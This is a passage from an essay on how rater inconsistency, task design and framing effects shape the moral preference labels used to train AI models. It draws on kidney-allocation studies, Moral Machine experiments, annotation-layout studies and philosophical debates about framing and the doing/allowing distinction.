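The link between inconsistency and permissiveness could reflect random error or real differences in judgment. Someone who moves the slider at random will average about 50, which looks lenient on a request that most people score at 80. If that explains the link, filtering removes noise and brings the average closer to what people think. But if the raters with high ratios are more tolerant, or draw finer distinctions, filtering excludes a point of view. Li and colleagues built their data set to preserve such disagreements, and found that men, liberals and more educated people tended to give lower harm ratings.

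Ghafouri and colleagues found that neither demographic nor psychological traits predicted a person's ratio to any useful degree. A filter based on the ratio would therefore probably not exclude an entire demographic group, but it would still change whose views count. Whether a developer may make that change is partly an ethical question.

### The same kidney decision, several times

The kidney studies repeated identical cases, so the researchers didn't have to find equivalent items. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) ran two small experiments in which people chose which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in features such as the years of life they would gain and their number of dependents. Participants made 60 choices in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks, and six cases appeared in every session.

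The analysis covers 19 people in one experiment and 52 in the other. In the larger experiment, people departed from their own most common answer at most 1% of the time on the three easy cases and 12% to 14% of the time on the three contested ones. Only five of the 52 answered each of the six cases the same way every time. Participants could correct a choice before confirming it and did so in fewer than 2% of trials, so accidental choices explain little of this inconsistency.

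Keswani and colleagues then repeated the study on a larger scale. They described each patient by eight features and again showed everyone 60 pairs per session. Six pairs appeared twice in every session, and sessions were about 45 hours apart on average. The easiest pairs had seven features favouring one patient and one favouring the other, while the hardest had four on each side. The results cover only the 404 people who completed at least three sessions, out of 1,227 who passed the attention checks. If the people who dropped out were less careful, a typical pool of raters would give less stable judgments than these figures suggest.

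Keswani and colleagues define response stability as the proportion of times a person chose their more common answer to a repeated case. Someone who picks patient A in eight showings out of ten has a stability of 80%. On average, people departed from their more common answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the case. Guessing every time would produce a rate of only about 34% to 38% over six to ten showings, because chance alone makes one answer more common, so the 20% figure is worse than it may appear.

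These rates are similar to those for other moral dilemmas. Boerstler and colleagues cite Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's finding that 8% to 20% of people reversed their verdict when they saw the same dilemma about sacrificing some people to save others a second time. Experiments that show the same people both framings of a dilemma have to allow for this much switching.

Order may cause some of the instability. In both kidney studies, the researchers shuffled the patients' positions and the order of the features each time they showed a case, so that participants wouldn't recognize the repeats. Someone who tends to favour the patient on the left, or the feature at the top of the list, would therefore seem to change their mind.

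### Noise or a change of values?

People can also change how they weigh the features, which would alter their answers to many cases at once. To detect this, Keswani and colleagues trained a simple statistical model on each person's 60 answers from a single session. They then compared the predictions of two sessions' models on 10,000 random pairs of patients. Model stability is the agreement between the two models, corrected for chance:

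model stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the models agree on 80% of pairs and would agree on 50% by chance, model stability is (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 0.6. Model stability declined slightly as the time between sessions grew, with a correlation of −0.12.

Low model stability doesn't prove that a person's values changed, because 60 answers are too few to pin down how someone weighs eight features. Boerstler and colleagues tested a similar measure and found that models from different sessions of the same person agreed on about 80% of cases, compared with about 74% for models of different people. When the researchers replaced the participants with a computer that always followed the same rule, the models still agreed on only about 88%. More than half of the apparent change within a person could therefore come from the method.

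Answers were less stable on harder cases, meaning those where the two patients scored nearly the same under the person's own weighting of the features. They were also less stable among people who used more of the features and among those who took longer to decide. In the earlier study, the median time on each contested case was eight seconds for answers that departed from a person's usual choice and six seconds for the others. A developer who discarded quick answers would therefore leave much of the instability in the data.

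Keswani and colleagues conclude from these associations that the instability isn't just random noise. The link with difficulty is weak evidence for this, because the standard choice model predicts that random choice produces more reversals when the rewards are close, even if values don't change.

Better evidence comes from how well a model predicts people's later answers. Keswani and colleagues split participants at the median of each measure, which left 147 people who were stable on both and 153 who were unstable on both. They trained two kinds of neural network on each person's answers separately, and GPT-2, a small language model, on everyone's answers together. All three methods had higher error rates for the unstable group, by 5 percentage points for GPT-2 and about 16 for the networks.

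Some of this extra error is unavoidable. If someone departs from their usual answer to a case 20% of the time, even a perfect account of their values will fail to predict one answer in five. But in the unstable group, the error grew with distance from the session used for training, whereas noise alone would have kept it constant. The increase was significant for models trained on three of the four sessions tested and just short of significant for the other, so at least some of these people were probably changing how they decided.

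Even stable participants came to rely somewhat more on their most important feature as the sessions went on. They may have been tired and taking shortcuts, or they may have worked out what mattered most to them. A developer would want to ignore the change if it came from fatigue and learn from it if it came from clearer priorities, but the choices look the same either way.

### Which errors average out

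Random errors push answers in both directions, so more labels can cancel them out. Suppose every rater thinks patient A should receive the kidney, but each answer has an independent 20% chance of going to patient B. The majority of five answers will favour A 94% of the time, and the majority of 25 will do so more than 99.9% of the time.

A directional shift pushes answers the same way. Suppose the same raters see a description that leads 55% of them to choose B. A majority of five answers will favour A 41% of the time, and a majority of 101 will do so only 16% of the time. Collecting more labels then makes the developer more confident in a verdict that the raters would reject under another description.

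PluriHarms contains an apparent example of each. In the security pair, 22% of people rated the two versions more than 30 points apart, but the averages differed by only 1.1 points because the individual shifts almost cancelled out. In the reactor pair, a similar share of people did so, but the average fell by 14.9 points. Adding more raters of the same kind wouldn't remove this drop, whether it is a framing effect or a response to a real difference between the requests.

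Random error that averages out leaves the learner's ranking of the options correct, but the learner still underestimates how much the raters care. If 95% of answers favour A, the standard model with β = 1 gives a reward difference of 2.9. If noise lowers that share to 80%, the inferred difference falls to 1.4, and collecting more labels won't correct this.

A developer can sometimes turn a directional shift into a random one by changing the task, for instance by shuffling the patients' positions, as the kidney researchers did. If patient A had always appeared on the left, any preference for the left would have counted as support for A. Repeating a task without varying it can't expose such a shift. If a developer gave thousands more people the disease problem only in the "saved" wording, they would still favour the sure programme by about the same margin.

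## How does the design of an annotation task change the answers?

Developers can change raters' answers without changing the moral case. In one experiment, splitting one screen of the task into two raised the share of tweets that raters labelled offensive by 7 percentage points. In another, 88% of people wanted self-driving cars to spare women rather than men, but only about 2% did when they had a third answer option. Some design changes alter the question, so a different answer isn't always an error, but a learner that receives only the label can't distinguish an error from an answer to a different question.

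### Judging the act or its programmer

Chen and Xie (2026), in *The Alignment Target Problem*, asked 1,002 US adults about a runaway mine train carrying four miners. Diverting it would save the four but kill another miner on a side rail. Participants said whether diverting the train was permissible and whether it should happen. They were divided into groups that differed in whose conduct they judged.

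| Whose conduct people judged | Permissible to divert | Should divert |
|---|---|---|
| A repairman at the switch | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| A repair robot at the switch | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| The same robot, with a mention that the company's engineers programmed it | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| The engineers who program the robot | 62.9% | 65.3% |

Chen and Xie conclude that people judge the repairman and the robot alike but apply stricter, more rule-based standards to the robot's design. Support for "should" was 13.4 points lower for the engineers than for the robot (p = 0.001), which is strong evidence of stricter standards. The evidence is weaker when the engineers are compared with the repairman, where the gap was 7.8 points (p = 0.058). A clear majority in every group approved of diverting the train. The similarity between the repairman and the robot is also uncertain, because with about 250 people per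 group, a real gap of five points could easily go undetected.

Mentioning the engineers lowered approval by about 10 points on both questions. This difference between the two robot groups is close to a pure framing effect, since every robot has a programmer whether or not the question mentions one. Chen and Xie suggest the mention might matter morally because programming turns a tragic exception into a standing rule for future cases, and because some people object to leaving such decisions to a machine at all.

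With β = 1, the standard choice model converts the repairman's 71% into a reward difference of 0.90 and the programmed robot's 62% into 0.49. The learner would favour diverting the train in both cases, but only about half as strongly for the robot. A developer therefore has to decide whether to ask what a person should do, what an AI should do or what its designers should make it do. Raters may also switch between these questions without being told to. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments by Treiman and co-authors in which people changed their answers because they believed they were training an AI, sometimes overriding their own judgment to teach it a norm.

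Answers also depend on whether people are asked if an act is "permissible" or if it "should" be done. Of the 333 people who called diverting the train impermissible, 89 still thought it should be done. Chen and Xie suggest that in a tragic dilemma, people may see an act as both required and forbidden.

### Forced choices and the option of equality

The Moral Machine made people choose between two accidents, so nobody could answer that the car should ignore the victims' age or sex. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argued that this format made people appear to want to treat lives unequally.

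About 2,350 people in the United States and Britain answered simpler questions. When participants had to choose between saving men and saving women, 87.7% chose women. When other participants could also choose to treat both groups equally, 97.9% did so. Equal treatment was the most common answer to every question except whether to save more people or fewer.

A forced choice records which option someone favors, even if they favor it only slightly. If nearly everyone favors the same option, fitting the standard model gives a strong preference. With β = 1, the 87.7% becomes a reward difference of 1.96, more than twice the difference for the repairman, even though hardly anyone wanted a car to act on the preference.

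In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020), the Moral Machine researchers objected that the word "kill" appeared in the first two options but not in the third, which was equal treatment. They argued that equal treatment would look worse if it were described as killing both groups indiscriminately. Bigman and Gray had used more neutral wording in a second study, where the third option had the car decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. With that wording, support for equality fell by 16 to 27 points on half of the questions. But 92.6% still wanted cars to ignore gender, so the missing word explains little of that result.

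The reply also compares choices with ratings. After making their choices, 585,531 Moral Machine users adjusted sliders to show how much each feature should count, with the midpoint representing equality. The ratings confirmed strong preferences for saving humans over pets, more people over fewer, the young over the old, and pedestrians who were crossing legally. On gender and fitness, the most common position was the midpoint. Choices and ratings clearly conflicted only on social status, where people's choices favoured saving high-status people but their ratings favoured equality.

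Each slider started at an estimate based on the user's earlier choices, which may have pulled the ratings towards those choices. The agreement between the two methods is therefore less impressive, but the conflict over status is more convincing, because users moved the slider to equality even though it started in favour of high status.

"Equal treatment" also leaves open what the car should do. In *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025) gave 102 people a third option that spelled out a rule. On average, 76% chose this option when the rule was to stay on course, 67% when it was to pick a victim at random and 61% when it was to alternate. The popularity of staying on course may partly reflect omission bias. Answers varied even more with how the victims differed, as 90% chose impartiality between men and women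 but only 41% did so between a child and an elderly person. In Bigman and Gray's two studies, 77% and 61% had chosen equal treatment on age.

Forced choices therefore greatly exaggerated the preferences about gender and status. The preference for saving the young is harder to dismiss because it also appeared with the sliders and in the study by Paulo and colleagues.

A developer who offers an "equal" option must also decide how to use the answers. One common method counts a tie as half a vote for each side. For the gender question, this would shrink the reward difference from 1.96 to at most 0.04. But it treats a preference for equal treatment as indifference. Someone who wants equal treatment would object if cars always spared women, while an indifferent person wouldn't mind. Scores for individual outcomes can't represent that objection, because it concerns the car's rule across many accidents.

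"Undecided" is different again, because an undecided person may think one option is better without knowing which. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues excluded "can't tell" answers from their data. If a developer did the same with "equal" answers to the gender question, the result would depend on the remaining 2% of participants.

### Changing the question to suit the algorithm

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used task design to make people's answers fit a learning algorithm's assumptions. In their driving game, players lose one point per move, gain one for a coin and gain 50 for reaching the goal. When people compare two stretches of play, an algorithm can assume they prefer the one that scored more points or the one with better decisions. Under the second assumption, it measures a stretch by its regret, which is how much its moves reduced the best final score still available.

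Suppose the vehicle starts six moves from the goal. In one stretch, it drives three moves towards the goal and scores −3. In another, it drives three moves away, collects two coins and scores −1. The second stretch scores higher, but it has a regret of 4 because it lowers the best possible final score from 50 − 6 = 44 to −1 + 50 − 9 = 40. The first stretch keeps 44 within reach, so it has no regret. An algorithm that assumes people compare stretches by one of these measures when they use the other will misinterpret a sensible choice.

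The researchers tried to move people towards each rule in three ways: showing the relevant number beside each stretch, training people to calculate it, and changing the question. The control question was "Which path do you prefer?" For the alternatives, they asked which path had "better immediate outcomes" or reflected "better decision-making".

| Change to the task | People per group | Shift towards points scored | Shift towards low regret |
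|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the number | 39–43 | Significant | Significant |
| Training, same game | 10 | Significant | Significant |
| Training, then a different game | 10 | Significant | None |
| Changing the question | 9 | Small but significant | Not significant |

Displaying the number works only if the designer already knows the reward, so it is a proof of concept. The other two changes are practical, though the groups were very small. The researchers also tried new questions in a version of the game with tunnels that lead to random places. One of them, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", was meant to make people consider the expected final score. Its only significant effect was to move answers towards low regret, so even careful designers may not know which judgment their wording will bring out.

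Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that their method changes how people turn their underlying rewards into choices, without changing the rewards themselves. They could check what the algorithm learned because they had taught everyone the point values. Labels from people trained to compare points fitted the algorithm's assumed choice rule much better, but the reward learned from them led to comparatively poor play. The researchers attribute this to a known difficulty in recovering rewards under that rule.

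Moral questions have no known point values. Asking raters which act has better outcomes directs their attention to consequences, while asking which act reflects better decision-making directs it to conduct. Moral theories disagree about how much each matters. A developer could train raters to count lives and get very consistent labels, but those labels would largely reflect the training.

Giving annotators the same item more than once can partly test whether a new question reduces noise or changes their judgment. If individuals become more consistent but the majority verdicts stay the same, the new question has probably removed noise. If the verdicts change, it may have brought out a different judgment, and consistency can't show which judgment is closer to what people value.

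*Helpful, Harmless, Honest?* (D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth, 2026) describes RLHF as a mixture of survey research and content moderation. A survey is supposed to find out what people think, so telling raters in advance what counts as a good answer threatens its construct validity (whether it measures what it claims to measure). In content moderation, such instructions are the policy that raters are supposed to apply. Both uses can be legitimate, but a developer who instructs raters to prefer cautious replies can't then present the raters' labels as evidence that people prefer caution.

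D'Alonzo and colleagues find that current RLHF falls short of survey standards in construct validity, in defining whose opinions the data represent, and in combining and interpreting the answers. They also read OpenAI's public documents since 2017 and conclude that developers disclose too little about RLHF for outsiders to judge whose values it reflects.

### Screens and the order of tasks

The layout of the screen can change people's answers even when the definitions and items stay the same. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) had 917 people label 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language. They randomly assigned each person to one of five layouts, and three people labelled each tweet in each layout.

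| Layout | Offensive | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both labels on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

The single screen produced the fewest labels of both kinds. Kern and colleagues suspect this layout is also the most common, because it needs fewer clicks. When people went through all the tweets twice, they used each label less often if it came in the second round, possibly because they were tired. In an earlier experiment by Beck and co-authors, which Kern and colleagues summarize, raters found hate speech in 46.6% of tweets when that question came first and 39.3% when it came second.

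Kern and colleagues then trained a separate BERT model, a small language model, on the labels from each layout. On a test set that pooled all the layouts, the model trained on single-screen labels had a balanced accuracy of 77.2% for offensive language, compared with 79.2% to 80.2% for the other four. The other four models' predictions were also more similar to one another than to this model's predictions.

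The effect on the models is less certain than the effect on the labels. If each model had learned its layout's standard, it should have done best on test labels from the same layout, but it didn't. The study also didn't have two separate groups of raters use the same layout, so some of the disagreement between models may come from differences between the raters.

Earlier items can change the standard a rater applies to later ones. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) describes an annotator who noticed giving lower subjectivity scores after several highly subjective texts in a row. Each annotator saw the texts in a different random order, which kept such shifts from always affecting the same texts.

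### Letting earlier answers choose the next question

Researchers cannot randomize the order of questions when a program chooses each one based on the previous answers. This method, called active learning, is meant to reduce the number of questions needed to learn a person's preferences. After each answer, the program updates its estimate of how the person weighs the features of a case, then picks the comparison likely to be most informative.

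*On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) tested two such programs against random questioning, using simulated people who answered up to 50 comparisons. In some tests, the way these people weighed the features of each case changed partway through. When cases had five features and the change came after ten questions, the better program usually overtook random questioning again within about ten more. When cases had ten features and the change came after 20 or 30 questions, both programs often did no better than random questioning for the rest of the session, and sometimes did worse. The outdated answers kept influencing which questions the programs asked.

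The better program still did better than asking random questions when noise affected only the simulated person's final answer, but active learning had almost no advantage when noise made the person's weights vary from one question to the next.

These simulations involved no human participants, and preferences changed at a fixed point regardless of the earlier cases. Real order effects may cause a further problem, because people who answer the first questions differently will then see different cases, and the program can record the influence of those cases as a difference in values. One of the two programs also selects comparisons that it predicts the person would find nearly tied, and the kidney studies found that people's answers are least stable on such cases. A developer could limit these problems by mixing random questions and exact repeats into the sequence.

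### The rater's state

Long sessions and distressing material may also change what raters prefer. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that raters under sustained strain may come to favour replies that offer immediate emotional validation. They propose an audit but have no data showing that this happens to preference raters. Their evidence about strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling.

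They calculate that if a fraction f of the labels comes from strained raters, and strain raises the probability of choosing a reply by δ, the overall probability rises by f × δ. With f = 0.2 and δ = 0.15, it rises by 3 percentage points. Collecting more labels won't remove this directional shift. Shared conditions also make raters' answers less independent. In one illustration, 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide only as much information as about 48 independent raters.

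A rise from 50% to 53% changes the inferred reward difference by 0.12. With the penalty strength of 0.1 from the disease example, optimization would raise the reply's share from 50% to about 77%. These inputs are all hypothetical, so the calculation shows only that a small shift could matter.

The auditor would check whether raters' preferences drift during a session or after many distressing prompts, after accounting for changes in topic, model and instructions. The most direct test requires each rater's history, which only developers and their contractors have. Outsiders could test whether models are unusually validating in conversations about distress, but a company may have deliberately trained its model to behave that way.

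Some evidence suggests that a task can affect ratings by changing what raters have in mind. *Activating the Annotator* (2026) describes a version of a harm-rating task designed to bring out raters' lived experience. The average harm rating was 3.12 in that version and 2.78 in the control version. This was a deliberate change to the task, so it doesn't show that fatigue or distress has a similar effect.

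### A collection plan for one moral question

Suppose a developer wants to learn which programme people favour in the disease problem, and how far the answer depends on the task. The developer recruits 1,600 people and varies three things:

- The description is about lives saved or about deaths.
- The sure programme comes first or second.
- The question is what a health ministry should do, or what developers should program an AI adviser to recommend.

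These choices combine into eight versions, with 200 people randomly assigned to each. The developer can measure the effect of each choice by comparing 800 people with the other 800, with a margin of error of about 5 points. The margin is about twice as wide when the developer tests whether one choice changes the effect of another, such as whether valence matters less for the AI adviser.

Participants can choose either programme, "equally good" or "I can't decide", and the developer stores the last two as separate answers. The disease problem and ten unrelated dilemmas appear in random order. The other dilemmas can have crossed versions of their own, so the same 1,600 people can help answer eleven questions.

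When the participants return a week later, half see the same version of the disease problem again and half see it with only the valence reversed. If 12% change their answer after an exact repeat and 60% do so after the reframing, the frame accounts for about 48 percentage points of the switching. The developer can also count switches in each direction, which isn't possible when each person sees only one version.

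At the end, participants see both descriptions side by side. They say whether the descriptions differ in any way that matters to them and which answer they would keep. The developer stores these responses separately from the original answers because showing the descriptions together also frames the question.

Each answer needs a record like this one:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Rater and session | Rater 417, second session |
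| Valence | Deaths |
| Position of the sure programme | Second |
| Question | What to program an AI adviser to recommend |
| Instructions | Version 3, which mentions AI training |
| Previous item | Organ donation |
| Place and time in session | Seventh of 11 items, after 14 minutes |
| Answer | Gamble |

For first-session participants who chose a programme, the developer can then fit a choice model that includes the frame:

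log-odds of choosing the sure programme = r + vV + pP + qQ

V, P and Q stand for valence, position and question. Each is +½ for one version and −½ for the other, so v, p and q measure how far switching versions moves the answer. If people answer as Tversky and Kahneman's students did, and position and question make no difference, v is 2.21 and r is −0.16. The negative r slightly favours the gamble, but r is only the midpoint between the answers to the two descriptions, and a developer who thought one description was better would have a reason to weight it more.

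Because the valence of each answer is recorded, an uneven split between the descriptions no longer biases r, though it makes the estimates less precise.

The full plan is too expensive for every item in a large preference data set. A developer could use it for a sample of contested moral questions. For everything else, the developer could shuffle the order and save the frame with each answer, which costs very little.

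## When is a framing effect a bias, and when does it reveal a value?

When someone's moral judgment changes with the description, this proves a mistake only if the two descriptions agree on everything that matters morally. "Lives saved" and "lives lost" nearly meet this condition, though readers may interpret them slightly differently. Descriptions of an act and an omission meet it only under some moral theories, so whether a preference for omissions is an error or good judgment depends on which theory is true.

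### The argument for error

The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong published the best-known argument from framing effects to moral error in 2008. Demaree-Cotton sets out the reasoning behind it, which comes to four steps:

1. Two descriptions of a case agree in every morally relevant respect.
2. Cases that agree in every morally relevant respect deserve the same verdict.
3. A person judges the act wrong under one description and would have judged it not wrong under the other.
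4. Therefore, at least one of the two verdicts is mistaken.

Someone who thinks it is wrong to divert the trolley must still think so when they hear the story in a Scottish accent, because an accent has no bearing on ethics. If the choice between the words "kill" and "save" is just as irrelevant, it must not change their judgment either.

Diverting the trolley can't be both wrong and not wrong, so if people give both verdicts, one must be mistaken. The argument shows this without assuming which verdict is correct, so it doesn't identify the mistaken one.

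Moral intuitions are moral beliefs that people hold without inferring them from other beliefs. Sinnott-Armstrong argues that framing effects make these intuitions unreliable in many circumstances and that people ought to know this. He concludes that nobody is justified in trusting an intuition in those circumstances without independent support. Most verdicts that raters give on dilemmas are probably moral intuitions.

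Demaree-Cotton objects that he never estimates how often the frame decides the verdict. He sets no exact limit but suggests that a 45% chance of error is too high for a justified belief. Someone whose verdict depends on which of two descriptions they read is right under one and wrong under the other. If 20% of people are like this, and half of them read each description, framing guarantees that 10% of all answers are wrong. Framing alone would guarantee a 45% error rate only if 90% of people changed their verdict with the description.

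A developer who uses only one description faces a different risk. If the 20% all shift in the same direction, they are either all right or all wrong in that developer's data, and the developer can't tell which from the labels. McDonald and colleagues add that how much unreliability is acceptable depends on the stakes. An error rate of 10% might be tolerable in advice about etiquette but not in medical triage.

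The two answers must also really conflict, and in the disease problem they may not, because choosing one programme doesn't imply judging the other wrong. Someone who considers the programmes equally good makes no mistake by choosing one today and the other tomorrow. A researcher could test for indifference by raising the number of people the sure programme saves from 200 to 210. Anyone who was indifferent before should now choose the sure programme under both descriptions, so if the wording still reverses their choice, indifference doesn't explain it.

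### What readers take the words to mean

Two logically equivalent sentences can give a listener different information, because listeners also learn from the speaker's choice of wording. Sher and McKenzie called this information leakage in 2006. A surgeon can truthfully say that 80% of patients survive for five years or that 20% die within that time. Speakers tend to name the quantity that has grown from some starting point. McKenzie and Nelson found that people more readily called a half-filled glass "half empty" if it had started out full. A patient who hears "80% survive" can reasonably infer that the survival rate is higher than usual, or that the surgeon favours the operation.

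This is a good account of how people respond to advice, but it is less convincing for the disease problem, where participants are already told how many people will die if nobody acts. Most of the philosophers whom Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested knew about framing effects, so they had reason to suspect the wording was part of the experiment, but their judgments still shifted. A more direct test would be to tell participants that a coin toss had determined the wording, so that any remaining shift couldn't be an inference about what the speaker thinks.

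David Mandel raised a second doubt about equivalence, suggesting that people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200 people will be saved", and "400 people will die" as "at least 400 people will die". Such a reader might expect the sure programme to save 250 people under the first description and only 150 under the second. The gamble saves 200 on average, so this reader should choose the sure programme under the first description and the gamble under the second, and the reversal would be consistent.

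Mandel tested this by adding the word "exactly". With the original wording, 58% of participants chose the sure programme when it was described as saving 200 people, and 26% did when it was described as leaving 400 to die. With "exactly", 59% and 43% chose it. The gap halved, but with only about 38 people in each group, the reduction was not statistically significant. In *Exactly*, Simmons and Nelson (2013) repeated the experiment with about 98 people per group and found a strong framing effect despite the added word. They also report that in a colleague's classroom version, which always includes "exactly", 63% chose the sure programme under one description and 25% under the other. Mandel disputed their interpretation, but the larger samples make it unlikely that the "at least" reading explains most of the effect.

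*A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* points out another gap in the standard wording, which gives both possible results of the gamble but only half of the result of the sure programme. Readers learn that 200 people will be saved and have to infer what happens to the other 400. Earlier studies that filled in the missing half mostly found no framing effect, but they were small.

In *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, DeKay (2026) ran a much larger test with 1,697 US adults. Each participant made four choices, about a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire that threatened animals. DeKay varied which part of each outcome the descriptions mentioned. The table shows how often participants chose the gamble.

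| What the descriptions mention | "Saved" wording | "Die" wording |
|---|---|---|
| Standard: half of the sure result, both results of the gamble | 23.8% | 47.5% |
| Both halves of everything | 25.0% | 34.9% |
| Only the bad half of the sure result and the good result of the gamble | 62.0% | 82.3% |
| Only the good half of the sure result and the bad result of the gamble | 11.3% | 20.7% |

Complete descriptions reduced the gap between the wordings from about 24 percentage points to 10, which was still statistically significant. Selective mention had a much larger effect. Within the "saved" wording, the share of people choosing the gamble ranged from 11% to 62% depending on which halves of the descriptions they read, although anyone who knew the total could have worked out the rest by subtraction.

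Much of the classic effect therefore seems to come from what the descriptions leave out. A reader who fails to do the subtraction is making a mistake about the facts of the case, which a developer can prevent by stating those facts. The remaining 10 points are harder to excuse. In the only model in DeKay's comparison that accounted for them, people react less strongly to "400 people will not be saved" than to "no people will be saved". The negated phrase sounds milder, but that is no reason to choose a different programme. Information leakage could still explain part of the 10 points, because complete descriptions also show which words the writer preferred.

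Fisher, of University College London, argues that people who treat two equivalent descriptions differently are inconsistent only if they recognise the equivalence. Many people who show framing effects may not recognise it, so they may not be irrational. This is a fair defence of a rater who sees only one version, but it doesn't help a developer much, because a reasonable person's answer can still be wrong.

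### Can the same act deserve two evaluations?

The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez challenges the assumption that a description can never matter in itself. He defends cases in which a person knows that two descriptions apply to the same act and still values it differently under each. He doesn't defend the shift in the disease problem, where people tend to revise their answers once they see both versions.

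One of his examples is Agamemnon, the commander in Aeschylus's play, whose becalmed fleet can sail only if he sacrifices his daughter. He would rather obey the goddess who demands the sacrifice than fail his fleet, but he would rather fail his fleet than murder his daughter. He knows that obeying the goddess and murdering his daughter are the same act.

Bermúdez argues that framing sensitivity can be rational because people base their preferences on reasons, and a description brings some reasons to mind while obscuring others. In a complicated decision, the reasons may involve values that a person can't reduce to a single scale. Someone who tries to do justice to all of them may evaluate the same option differently under different descriptions.

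But Agamemnon has duties to both his daughter and his fleet, whatever he calls the sacrifice. If he can weigh them, the result should be the same under either description. If he can't, it seems more accurate to say that he has no settled preference than that he has two, and he still has to decide whether to sail. Bermúdez's example is more convincing as an account of how people discover their reasons than as a defence of letting a description determine their choice.

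On this reading, a framing effect can reveal values even when neither verdict is reliable. Someone who condemns the sacrifice when it is described as murder but approves of it when it is described as obedience cares about both the daughter and the fleet. A developer who collected judgments under only one description would find evidence of only one concern.

Daniel Kahneman was more pessimistic about some framing effects, claiming that "our moral intuitions are about descriptions, not about substance" (quoted in the lecture notes *Framing Effects*). If he is right, there is no underlying judgment for either frame to distort or for better measurement to find. *Framing Effects* concludes that there isn't enough evidence to tell whether this is true of ethical judgments. It can't be true of all of them, since people's verdicts on many cases barely change between frames.

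### Is harming someone only a kind of loss?

Some philosophers have used the disease problem to attack the moral distinction between doing and allowing harm. Most people think doing harm is worse than allowing it, for instance that drowning someone is worse than failing to rescue them. Warren Quinn and others defended this view with thought experiments on which people largely agree. In 1998, Tamara Horowitz offered a psychological explanation for that agreement. *Doing, Allowing, Gains, and Losses* (Colombo, 2018) describes her explanation and the debate that followed.

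Horowitz argued that what people call doing harm is a loss from a reference point, and what they call allowing harm is a failure to gain. People weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, so doing harm seems worse to them. But the reference point can change with the wording, as it does in the disease problem. If the distinction between doing and allowing harm is only a distinction between losses and failures to gain, people's verdicts on Quinn's cases are no evidence that it matters morally.

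Frances Kamm replied in 2007 that gains and losses describe how people end up, whereas doing and allowing concern how an agent brings that result about. In the disease problem, the disease kills people under both descriptions, so whoever chooses a programme only allows deaths. The "saved" wording makes the 400 deaths look like a gain the agent fails to provide, and the "die" wording makes them look like a loss the agent fails to prevent. Kamm thinks people find an unprevented loss worse than a denied gain, but less bad than a loss the agent imposes. She also holds that careful thought can correct the misleading impression, so framing does not affect a properly defined distinction between doing and allowing.

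Colombo accepts that the two distinctions are different but doubts that either is immune to framing. She suggests that Horowitz has the explanation backwards. On her account, "400 people will die" makes the sure programme seem like killing 400 people, and participants gamble to avoid doing harm. "200 people will be saved" makes the same programme seem like a rescue that allows some deaths as a side effect. Colombo also argues that Kamm can classify both versions as allowing harm only because Kamm already has a definition of doing and allowing harm, which people's intuitions were supposed to support.

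Colombo's hypothesis fits the original results as well as the standard explanation does, so those results can't decide between them. An experiment would have to vary loss and agency separately. Suppose a patient will die without a dose of medicine, and a neighbour's conduct leads to the death in one of four ways:

| | The patient loses a dose they had | The patient fails to get a dose |
|---|---|---|
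| The neighbour acts | Pours the dose away | Turns back the courier who is bringing it |
| The neighbour does nothing | Sees the dose about to spill and leaves it | Keeps a spare dose at home |

If Horowitz is right, we would expect people to condemn the neighbour more in the left column than in the right, with little difference between the rows. If agency matters separately, we would expect them to condemn the neighbour more in the top row, whichever column they read. Colombo warns that cases matched in every other respect are hard to design. Here, for example, the neighbour owns the spare dose, which could itself affect people's judgments.

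The trolley cases show that gains and losses can't explain every moral distinction people draw. In both the switch case and the footbridge case, one person who was safe dies and five people who were in danger survive, yet people accept diverting the trolley far more often than pushing the man. Dreisbach argues in *Impact of Psychological Research on Moral Theory* that nobody has shown that gains and losses explain people's verdicts on these cases better than moral principles do.

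van Roojen (1999), in *Reflective moral equilibrium and psychological theory*, objects to Horowitz's inference from causes to justification. He argues that she misunderstands how people reflect on their intuitive judgments when they reason about ethics. If people can examine an intuition and find good grounds for it, its psychological origin doesn't settle whether it is correct. Someone may dislike cruelty because of their upbringing and still be right about cruelty. The weakness of this reply is that reflection, at least of the brief kind that psychologists have tested, leaves framing effects in place.

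Horowitz's argument therefore weakens the intuitive support for the distinction between doing and allowing, but it doesn't show that the distinction is false. Colombo (2024), in *Doing, Allowing, Framing*, also notes that intuitions about the distinction are far from robust. A developer can't determine how much the distinction matters by counting how many raters draw it.

### Saved or lost, act or omission, "I" or "he"

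The case for treating a framing effect as an error is strongest for the wording of the disease problem. When both descriptions state how many people live and how many die, it is hard to name a morally relevant difference between them. Consequentialists, who judge acts only by their results, can't justify the remaining shift in judgment, because the results are the same. People who also care about rights and duties can't either, because the official adopts the same programme in the same way. The main excuses left are that people are indifferent between the programmes or that the wording may convey the writer's opinion.

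Acts and omissions differ in fact as well as in description. Suppose one doctor uses the only supply of a drug to save five patients and lets a sixth die. Another doctor kills a healthy visitor and uses his organs to save five patients. In each case, one person dies and five live, but most people would accept the first doctor's choice and condemn the second's.

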